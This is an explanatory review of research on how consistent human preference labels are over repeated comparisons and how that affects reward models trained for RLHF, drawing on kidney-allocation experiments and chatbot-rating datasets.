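# The stability of human preference labels and learned reward models over repeated comparisons

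## How comparisons train a reward model, and what can change over time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a clear explanation or a natural-looking robot movement. Usually, an annotator compares two options, such as two answers to the same question, and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Developers fit a reward model to many such labels so that it can score any option, then train the AI system to produce options that score highly.

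The procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference steady enough to measure. Lambert disputes this in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, saying that preferences "drift during and after labeling", which is a problem for developers who collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. This raises the empirical questions of whether annotators give the same answer when asked again, and whether a model learned from their answers becomes less accurate as the annotators work through more comparisons.

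### From choices to scores

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, describes the usual sequence for training a language model. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare pairs of its answers, and developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Developers can use the reward model's scores in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the underlying model. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the model on its own highest-scoring answers. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model to raise its expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

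Some comparison interfaces let annotators declare a tie, while the one used to collect preferences for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. Most developers reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so strong and slight preferences usually get the same label.

Many systems also repeat this sequence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which the system collects comparisons, updates the reward model, trains on the new scores and then draws its next comparisons from the resulting behaviour. An annotator who stays with such a project for a month will probably be judging a different sort of pair by the end.

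To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and sets the chance of choosing A over B to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score s gives the usual form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that the annotator will choose A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%.

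Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss, where the loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler prefers A and 1.31 if the labeler prefers B. A preference for B, the less expected label, also has a stronger effect on the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.73 for B, which lowers the difference, and 0.27 for A, which raises it.

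The Bradley-Terry model can therefore fit inconsistent answers, because it predicts the probability of each choice. Suppose an annotator sees one pair ten times and chooses A seven times. The best-fitting score difference is log(7/3), or about 0.85, and a more even split would give a smaller difference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising this loss recovers the true choice probabilities, given enough data, whenever some set of scores could have produced them. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". When no set of scores could have produced the true probabilities, the fitted model is the closest approximation that the Bradley-Terry form allows.

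However, the formula has no term for time. If an annotator chooses A nine times out of ten in the morning and five times out of ten in the afternoon, the total is fourteen out of twenty. The fitted difference is again 0.85, the same as for someone who chose A at a steady 70% rate all day.

### Three measurements that share a name

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones kept back from training) on which the model picks the option labelled as preferred. Guessing gives 50%. Lambert calls the measure "a proxy for a proxy" because it is two steps away from what developers care about, the behaviour of the system they eventually train. A more basic problem for this report is that "accuracy over time" can mean a learning curve, a fixed model's accuracy on later labels, or the reliability of the labels themselves.

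A learning curve shows held-out accuracy as the training set grows, and it should normally rise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1% to accuracy. In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a system to answer questions using a web browser, a doubling added about 1.8%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and all of them improved with more. The horizontal axis in these plots is the number of labels, not time. If researchers draw the smaller training sets at random from the whole pool, every set has the same mixture of early and late labels, so they can't tell from the curve whether the late ones are worse.

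To measure later-label accuracy, a researcher instead trains a model once, freezes it, and tests it on answers that people give afterwards. The training set stays the same size, so the benefit of extra data cannot hide a decline in accuracy. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used this design for choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They trained a model on a participant's answers from one session and measured its errors on successive batches of ten later answers. The errors grew for some participants.

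A decline of this kind can occur even if the person's preferences have not changed. Suppose a model picks the option a person really prefers on 90% of pairs, the person's labels match that preference 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Model and label then agree on 82% of pairs. If the labels become careless and match only 75% of the time, agreement falls to 70%, although neither the model nor the preference has changed. The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues show that options with close scores are harder to put in the right order, and that accuracy depends on how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. When they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same set, accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%.

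Label reliability by position in a session is how dependable an annotator's later answers are compared with earlier ones, such as the two-hundredth compared with the tenth. Researchers can measure it without a reward model by inserting repeated pairs, or pairs with a known right answer, at different points in the session.

A learning curve can rise while label reliability falls. For a single repeated pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the higher score to whichever option the annotator chose more often, so it amounts to a majority vote. Three answers that are each 80% reliable produce the right result 89.6% of the time. Adding two later answers that are each only 70% reliable raises this to 90.8%. If the two extra answers are each 60% reliable, the figure drops to 86.9%, because the fit gives weak answers the same weight as strong ones. The two extra answers help only if each is more than two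 thirds reliable. A real reward model shares information across many different pairs, so its threshold would be different.

Larger experiments also indicate that unreliable labels need not stop improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the reward a system can gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if the system can move far enough from its starting behaviour. The same relationship holds when the labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, and it fitted their experiments at different noise levels, with up to 300,000 comparisons. However, their labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than people, they measured reward gained rather than pairwise accuracy, and the noise did not get worse as labelling went on. The result therefore supports only the claim that more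 labels help even when they are noisy.

Noisy labels can still make the reward model worse. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simulation in which models were trained on a fixed amount of data with varying degrees of label corruption, then tested on clean data. Heavier corruption made the results more variable and increased regret, which is the true reward lost by relying on the learned scores. A team's reward model can therefore improve as it learns and still be worse than it would have been with steadier labels.

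### Agreement with other people and with oneself

Most projects that check their labels compare one annotator with another. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports and used the majority vote as the label. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat this figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and their best model reached 65.7%.

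That bound is uncertain because it depends on how the experts' disagreements are spread across pairs. It would be exact if the experts all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. If instead each expert had an 83% chance of choosing the better report on every pair, they would agree with each other about as often as the real experts did, but a model that always picked the better report would match the majority label about 92% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring agreement between experts, because that doesn't show whether any one expert would give the same answer if asked again.

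Self-agreement shows how stable a person's labels are. Researchers usually measure it by test-retest, giving the same items to the same person after an interval. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) places this method within a scheme by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who distinguished stability (a person agrees with their earlier self), reproducibility (different people agree) and accuracy (people agree with a given standard). Poor stability damages the other two, but they can be poor even when stability is perfect. For example, two annotators with opposite tastes that never change would each be consistent but would always disagree with each other.

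Researchers seldom measure whether people give the same label when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found 56 that reported this self-agreement. They also had sixteen people label the same texts twice, two weeks apart, on four tasks such as spotting offensive language. Different people agreed on 66.7% of labels, and individuals agreed with themselves on 74.2%. If everyone had shared the same leanings but answered inconsistently, they would have disagreed with each other about as often as with themselves. The two rates are close, so inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement between people in this sample. These figures can't be assumed to hold for preference labels in general, because participants labelled single texts and the researchers deliberately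 chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

The same paper proposes reading agreement between people together with self-agreement. Low agreement between people with high self-agreement would point to real differences of opinion, and low scores on both would point to ambiguous items or careless work. The scheme is sensible, but the paper's attempt to validate it failed. Researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories did not explain the scores.

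Keswani and colleagues measure self-agreement on comparisons as response stability, the share of a person's answers to one repeated comparison that match that person's most frequent answer. Someone who chooses patient A in eight of ten showings scores 0.8. With two options the score cannot fall below 0.5, and a person who decided all ten answers by coin toss would average about 0.62, so middling scores show less consistency than they seem to.

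Response stability covers only the pairs that the researcher repeats. To see whether a person's way of deciding has changed more broadly, Keswani and colleagues fit a separate model to each session's answers and compare the models' predictions on a large set of random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. This measure, decision-model stability, is different from retraining variation, which is the difference between reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds or starting points. Retraining variation would exist even if every annotator were perfectly consistent. Decision-model stability can fall because the person has changed, or because each session supplies a limited number of noisy answers about different pairs.

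A reward model's accuracy may drop on later labels for several reasons. Annotators may grow tired or bored, which would make their choices more random and lower the choice scale, a multiplier on the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Practice could have the opposite effect. Annotators may also change their criteria, for instance by giving more weight to one feature of the options and ignoring others. The pairs may become harder or just different, which is called pair shift. The reward model may also vary from one training run to the next, even if the people and the pairs stay the same.

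## The kidney allocation experiments: the same people asked again over two weeks

Two projects by researchers at Duke University and their collaborators provide the most direct evidence on whether people repeat their choices. In both, participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They returned for further sessions over up to two weeks, and each time they saw some pairs they had already judged.

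Kidney allocation is a good task for testing whether preferences are stable because each patient is described by a short list of facts, such as years on the waiting list. Researchers can fit a model to one person's answers from a single day and compare it with a model fitted to that person's answers from another day. Most RLHF labelling is messier because two long chatbot answers can differ in ways nobody has listed in advance.

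### Two small studies with up to ten sessions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons. In Study One, participants saw each patient's number of dependents, years of life gained from a transplant, drinks per day and crimes committed. In Study Two, they saw elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, weekly working hours after the transplant and obesity level.

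*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for what appears to be the same survey. Participants saw six pairs repeatedly, mixed in with others whose features were randomised, and answered a few very easy questions that checked whether they were paying attention. They had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and could change it before confirming, so answers that changed between repetitions are unlikely to be misclicks.

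In Study Two, response stability was about 99% on uncontroversial pairs and 86–88% on controversial ones. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time on average, with a spread of 14–15 percentage points. Since the spread is about as large as the average, some participants must have been far less consistent than others.

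The 99% figure helps to rule out inattention as the main explanation. If participants sometimes picked a patient at random without reading, about half of those picks would match their usual answer, so a 1% rate of changed answers means that they picked at random about 2% of the time. Random picking at the same rate on controversial pairs would account for only about one of the 12–14 points of instability. Inattention could explain more than this only if people were more careless with the difficult pairs, and the timings give little sign of that, since unstable answers took longer.

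Response stability also looks higher than the agreement a simple retest would give. If someone chooses patient A on 87% of showings, any two of their answers have a 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, chance of matching. That is close to the 74% self-agreement Abercrombie and colleagues found when people relabelled texts after two weeks. The tasks are very different, but both figures come from items on which people tend to disagree.

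People who change their answers on a few hard pairs can still be predictable overall. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Boerstler's data, which they describe as covering 15 people in Study One and 40 in Study Two. They fitted a single fixed model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and the rest for testing. An ordinary logistic model predicted 90% of the held-out choices in Study One and 89% in Study Two. However, the researchers split the answers without regard to when people gave them, so the training set included both early and late answers. A model trained this way can average over a gradual change, and its accuracy does not show whether the last session was harder to predict than the first.

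Sheraz and colleagues tried to use stability to improve predictions. They trained models on everyone's answers together, then added a measure of how often participants repeated their choices. Across three types of model and two datasets, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. Changes this small give the approach almost no support, though Sheraz and colleagues see potential in it. The result is unsurprising, because how often someone repeats an answer does not show which patient they prefer.

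### A larger study with six repeated pairs

Keswani and colleagues ran a similar experiment with many more people. They recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, asked each person to complete five sessions and paid $12 an hour. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of those who completed at least three sessions, only 132 of whom completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and the people who finished spent a little over eight days in the study.

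Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The patients had eight features, which covered most of those in the earlier studies plus the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who finished the study saw each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients, which made the repeats harder to recognise. They drew every feature at random for the other pairs.

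The researchers designed the six repeated pairs to vary in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features were meant to favour one patient and one feature the other. Two more pairs had two features favouring each patient and four that were equal, and the two hardest had four favouring each. In one of the hardest, the features meant to favour patient A were a longer wait (nine years against seven), more working hours a week (40 against 30), normal weight (B was underweight) and no criminal record (B had committed two serious crimes). Those meant to favour patient B were more dependents (four against two), more years of life gained (15 against 10), not drinking (A had one drink a day) and a lower chance of rejecting the kidney (1% against 2%).

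Response stability is the number of times a person chose their more frequent option divided by the number of times they saw the pair. The paper's formula, its stated range of 0.5 to 1 and its results all use this definition, but its text defines response stability as the fraction of answers that "deviate from the dominant response". That fraction would measure instability and could never exceed 0.5.

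Suppose one participant chooses patient A both times in each of the first three sessions, then B both times in each of the last two. A gets six of the ten choices, so response stability is 0.6. Another participant chooses each patient once in each of the first four sessions, then A twice in the fifth, and also scores 0.6. The first person seems to have changed their mind between sessions, while the second seems never to have had a firm view. The stability score doesn't distinguish them because it combines all ten answers. Comparing the two answers within each session would distinguish them, because the first person's answers match in every session and the second's match only in the fifth.

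On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The two easy pairs were clearly the most stable. To look for causes, Keswani and colleagues regressed response stability on how difficult the pair was for the person, how many features the person seemed to use and how long they took to answer, allowing for differences between people and between pairs.

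They scored the two patients in each pair with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the participant's answers to the other pairs, and treated pairs with closer scores as harder. Going from a score difference of 2 to a tie reduced expected stability by about 9 percentage points. People who spread their attention over more features were also less stable, with expected stability about 8 points lower for someone who relied equally on two features than for someone who relied on one. Expected stability was also about 8 points lower at the slow end of a person's range of response times than at the fast end.

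The paper concludes from these associations that response instability is not just "random noise". The result for difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, because random noise in the Bradley-Terry model produces the same pattern. Someone whose scores never change will choose the preferred patient 95% of the time when the two patients' scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A careless participant would also have smaller fitted weights, which would make every pair look difficult and produce the association across people too. The regression shows that instability is concentrated in close decisions, but not whether the person's view of those decisions has changed.

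Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give another explanation for inconsistent answers. They distinguish indifference, when someone has no strong reason to choose either option, from conflict, when someone has strong reasons on both sides and no settled way to weigh them. A person forced to choose may answer arbitrarily in either state. The hardest kidney pairs, with four features favouring each patient, seem likely to produce conflict. Flanigan and Si note that participants in an earlier kidney experiment often used an "undecided" option when they had one. The survey that Sheraz and colleagues describe had a prototype "flip a coin" button on the screen but did not use it. Some participants who changed their answers in these studies might therefore have consistently reported being undecided if they had been able to.

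### Comparing the models from different sessions

Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs, so Keswani and colleagues also calculated decision-model stability, using a logistic model for each session's 60 answers and 10,000 random pairs for the comparison. The formula is:

decision-model stability = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the models from two sessions choose the same patient, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they choose the first patient. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

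For example, suppose the models from a participant's first and second sessions agree on 80% of the random pairs, and each chooses the first patient half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so decision-model stability is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each chose the first patient 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, and the same 80% agreement would give a stability of 0.52.

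Decision models from sessions further apart in time agreed less. The correlation between the time gap and model stability was −0.12, which is statistically significant but very weak. The time gap accounts for less than 2% of the variation in stability ranks. The paper's text mistakenly calls the correlation "positive", but the graph's caption correctly calls it negative.

Models fitted to two sessions can have low agreement even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights on eight features exactly. Suppose someone applies the same rule without error in both sessions, and each session's model matches that rule on 90% of random pairs. If the two models' errors are independent, the models agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of pairs. With each patient chosen equally often, decision-model stability would be 0.64.

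Real people also answer with some randomness, which makes their rules harder to estimate. In one simulation by Cousins and colleagues, the decision-maker gives a patient one point each for gaining more years of life, having any dependents and having waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses whichever patient comes out ahead. With this amount of noise, a patient who leads by one point is chosen 84% of the time, and tied patients are equally likely to be chosen. The best model fitted to these choices predicted only 76% of them, although the rule and the amount of noise never changed. Models fitted to separate batches of such choices would agree with each other less often than models fitted to choices made without noise.

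The form of a person's rule can also affect how stable the fitted model is. Cousins and colleagues found that one participant in Boerstler's Study One cared mainly whether a patient had any dependents and gave little extra weight to a second one. This participant considered life years only when the patient had no dependents. A logistic model can't represent either habit because it gives each feature a fixed weight. It finds the best compromise for the pairs it sees, and that compromise can differ between sessions even if the person's rule stays the same.

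Estimation error and steady noise should reduce agreement as much between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones. The correlation of −0.12 between time gap and agreement is therefore better evidence that people changed than the overall level of agreement is, but it suggests that the average change over eight days was small.

### The four groups of participants

Because an average can hide a few people who change a lot, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each stability measure, which gave four groups. Answers and models were both stable for 147 people and both unstable for 153. Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had unstable answers but stable models. The mixed groups were small because the two measures were strongly correlated, at 0.65.

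The method of sorting people by decision-model stability may be flawed. The formula adds up the stability between each pair of consecutive sessions, so someone who completed five sessions has four terms, while someone who completed three has only two. As printed, the formula does not divide by the number of terms. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early would tend to get low totals and end up in the "unstable" half, even if they were consistent.

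The groups seemed to change in different ways. For each session, Keswani and colleagues calculated how evenly a participant's model spread its weight over the eight features. In both groups with stable answers, the weight became less evenly spread from session to session, and the most important feature gained weight. These participants may have been saving effort as they grew tired, or settling on what mattered to them. In both groups with unstable answers, the weight stayed spread over many features.

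The narrowing spread is better evidence of a systematic change than low agreement between models is, because estimation error would not normally shift the spread in the same direction session after session. However, the later sessions include only people who were still taking part. If people with simple rules were more likely to continue, the average spread would narrow even if nobody changed.

For the group with unstable answers and models, the paper reports "significant updates" in the importance of different features, citing a correlation of 0.74 between session number and model shift, a running total of the squared changes in feature importance between consecutive sessions. This total can never fall, so it rises with session number for anyone whose fitted weights are not identical every time. Estimation error alone would produce a strong positive correlation. A faster rise in this group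 could reflect real change, or noisier answers that make the weights harder to estimate.

Even large errors in a model's feature weights may have little effect on its choices. Flanigan and Si simulated a person whose priorities never changed but who tossed a coin whenever they felt torn or indifferent. A model that assumed the answers followed the standard Bradley-Terry pattern got the weights wrong by at least 14% of the largest possible error. On average, its choices lost only 0.5% of the difference in value between the best and worst options. Feature weights that change from one session to the next are therefore weak evidence that someone would choose different patients.

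Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the fitted models least well among people with stable answers, who reported using more features than their choices reflected. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and there was no clear difference when people ranked the features instead. Neither measure suggested that consistent participants were better at describing how they decided.

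### Does a model predict unstable people less well?

Keswani and colleagues next tested how well preference models could predict each group's choices. For each participant, they trained two kinds of neural network on 80% of that person's answers and tested them on the rest. One was a Bradley-Terry model in which the network scored each patient, and the other was an ordinary classifier. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers combined.

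The individual Bradley-Terry models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. The gap was similar for the ordinary classifier. People who were stable on only one measure fell in between, with error rates about 11 points below those of the least stable group.

With the pooled GPT-2 model, the gap in error rate between the least and most stable groups was only 5 points, but the model made more errors than the individual models for every group, including the least stable. Oddly, its error rate was 3 points higher for the most stable group than for the mixed groups. Keswani and colleagues suggest that training on the whole population makes the model worse at predicting individuals. Someone who consistently follows an unusual rule would be easy to predict from their own answers but hard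 to predict from other people's.

The 16-point gap is not an independent test of whether instability causes errors, because the researchers formed the groups from the same answers they used to train and test the models. If someone chooses their usual patient in only 80% of showings of a pair, a model can correctly predict at most 80% of those answers on average. Noisy answers also make the models from different sessions differ, which lowers decision-model stability. Participants with noisy answers would therefore end up in the least stable group and have high error rates even if their preferences had not changed. A cleaner test would group people using their first few sessions and measure prediction errors only on later ones.

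### Does the error grow as people answer more comparisons?

In the test that comes closest to measuring accuracy over time, Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session, froze it, and tracked its errors on later batches of ten answers. They did this for each of the first four sessions and checked whether the errors increased with the number of comparisons since training.

Apart from the six repeated pairs and the attention checks, the researchers drew the patients in the same random way every time, so the comparisons did not get systematically harder. A rising error rate must therefore come from the participants or from which of them stayed in the study.

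In the group with unstable answers and models, errors rose significantly after training on session one, three or four. After training on session two, the rise was just short of significance (p = 0.06). The main text mentions only that the slopes were smaller for the other three groups, but the appendix gives regression results for all four. The table shows how much the error rate of the individual Bradley-Terry models rises for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of comparisons since training. For every group except the most stable, the value is the baseline slope plus that group's adjustment.

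| Group | Trained on session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Stable answers, unstable models | −0.001 | 0.006 | 0.025 | −0.005 |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.003 | 0.022 |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.023 |

Errors rose even among the most stable participants, although the paper's summary mentions a rise only for people with unstable answers and models. The rise among the most stable participants was significant for the first three training sessions, or for the last three with the ordinary classifier. The mixed groups have no consistent pattern. According to the appendix, errors in the least stable group rose after sessions one, two and four, which conflicts with the main text. The coefficients fit the main text better, since the slope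 after session two is close to zero.

The increases are modest. If the logarithm is natural, the error rate of the model trained on session one would be about 4 percentage points higher on the 240th later comparison than on the tenth for the least stable group, and about 2 points higher for the most stable group. The two groups' error rates were already about 10 points apart at the start of the period, so most of the difference between stable and unstable people was present from the first comparisons after training and had little to do with time.

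The significance tests also overstate the certainty of these slopes. The regression for the first training session has 28,219 observations, but dividing the later answers into separate batches of ten would have given fewer than 10,000, even if all 404 participants had finished the study. The observations must therefore overlap or otherwise reuse the same answers, and each participant contributes many of them. Ordinary regression assumes that observations are independent, so correct standard errors would be larger, and some of the smaller slopes might no longer be significant.

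The results for the least stable group also have a selection problem. Keswani and colleagues identified these people partly by the disagreement between each person's models across the whole study, including the sessions used to measure later errors. Selecting people whose models drifted apart makes it more likely that an early model will predict their later answers badly. The slopes for this group may show how quickly a model becomes outdated for people already known to change, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many new annotators will be this unstable.

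Dropout affects all of these results. The analysis excludes about 71% of participants, most of them because they completed fewer than three sessions. Even among the remaining 404, the comparisons furthest from training come only from those who kept returning. If people whose answers were becoming erratic were more likely to leave, the error curves would rise too slowly. The researchers also discarded sessions with a failed attention check and answers that were unusually fast or slow. These steps are sensible for studying moral preferences, but they remove some of the careless answers that a labelling project would want to detect.

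## How often annotators repeat their judgement of AI answers

There is much less evidence about repeated judgements of AI answers than about repeated judgements of kidney patients. It comes from one small repeat test on comparisons, a reanalysis of existing ratings, and repeat tests on other kinds of labelling.

### Ten people and 75 comparisons

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains the test closest to ordinary preference labelling. It tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Each participant built a profile from their own ChatGPT history and supplied questions they had recently asked. A language model answered each question twice, once with nine entries from the profile and once without. The participant then said which answer they would prefer to receive, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in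 the middle.

Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better (59%).

These participants had good reason to know what they wanted, because the questions and personal details were their own. The answers in each pair also differed more than usual, because a language model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and the researchers kept the 15 with the most substantial differences. Even so, participants repeated their judgements less often than the roughly 77% implied by answers to the controversial kidney pairs. One possible reason is that two answers can differ greatly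 in content and still be about equally appealing. Under the study's ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memory 39% of the time and the one without it 42% of the time, so many pairs may have given them good reasons to choose either answer.

People probably reversed their choice less often than the 68% agreement rate suggests. Each of the 75 first judgements favoured one of the two answers, so someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as inconsistent. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If ties were equally common in the second session, they would account for about 13 of the 24 mismatches. Participants would then have favoured the same answer in 51 of the other 62 comparisons, or 82%.

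The sample is also very small. Treating the 75 answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave them. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few answers it could easily have arisen by chance.

### Ratings of similar prompts

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is. They used a text-similarity model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's rate of inconsistency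 was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The overall rate in PRISM is far below the median, so annotators with many similar pairs must have been much more consistent than those with few.

The PRISM rate does not measure how often people changed their minds, because the researchers matched the prompts and the answers being scored could differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical prompts and answers, and in 44 of these the answers also came from the same model. In almost all of the other 71, the annotator had given different scores to different answers, which is how a rating scale is meant to be used.

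We can't calculate a rate from the 44 exact repeats either, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only those with scores at least 15 points apart, and a rate would also require the number of exact repeats with closer scores. The 44 cases do show that large changes happen. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The average gap reported for PRISM is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The gap averages 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, but four in five pairs differed by less than 15. The other 136 pairs, which were inconsistent, would therefore have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, yet the 44 exact repeats differed by only 35.

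Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the exact repeats using ideas from survey research, where Converse (1964) found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. They classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference and answered anyway. Another 14 are "constructed preferences", which people form from whatever considerations come to mind at the time. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attribute four of the other five cases to careless reading or confusion about the task, and the last to a real but unsettled opinion.

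Both explanations are plausible, but the classification does not test them. The coders classified inconsistencies partly by asking whether anyone could hold a stable preference about that kind of content. The paper's finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from this rule.

A rating can also change without changing the preference label. Suppose someone scores two answers at 80 and 60 on Monday, then at 60 and 40 on Friday. Both ratings fail the 15-point test, but the person prefers the same answer each time. If the scores instead go from 52 and 50 to 50 and 52, both ratings pass the test, but the preference reverses.

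The 673 PluriHarms observations come from 100 annotators but only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful than the other, so a gap between the ratings may be correct.

For the equivalent pairs, 29% of the 281 observations had a gap of more than 15 points, and 17% had a gap of more than 30. For the other pairs, the paper calls 65% of the 392 observations "marginally inconsistent", although it defines this as a gap of 16 to 30 points in the expected direction. Only 8% had a gap of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. The counts also conflict, since 65% of 392 is about 255, but the paper reports only 240 observations with a gap of at least 15 points in the whole dataset.

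The 29% figure is therefore the most useful, but it measures sensitivity to wording, not change over time, and it depends on whether the three pairs really are equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first at 100 and the second at 0. Both requests are dangerous, but a hurried reader might mistake the second for an engineering question.

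### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements and does not simply average out.

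The rating scale could produce some of this pattern. An annotator who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 will rarely have a 15-point gap, so they look both strict and consistent. Someone who uses the whole scale has more room to be inconsistent and will usually have a lower average. Separating this effect from real instability would require comparing annotators who use the scale in similar ways.

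Removing many annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so the 18.6% needs comparing with the result of random removal. The higher ratings of consistent annotators don't show that the stricter verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little of the inconsistency, so a project probably couldn't screen for it without repeating some questions.

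### Repeat tests on other labels

Researchers can measure how consistent annotators are by repeating questions without telling them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two experienced researchers judge uses of the phrase "rather than" in academic papers, some of them written by AI. The annotators marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each batch, 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence appeared again later. In the main set, one annotator gave the same label both times for 76% of the repeated items, and the other for 84%. In a second set that included papers written by GPT models, the figure was 80% for both annotators.

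These rates overstate the annotators' consistency because both annotators marked nearly four in five uses from 2026 papers as legitimate. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would match nearly two thirds of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other on 74% of the main set, only slightly less often than the first agreed with themselves. However, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the annotators agreed with themselves much more than with each other about which uses were annoying, which suggests that their tastes did differ.

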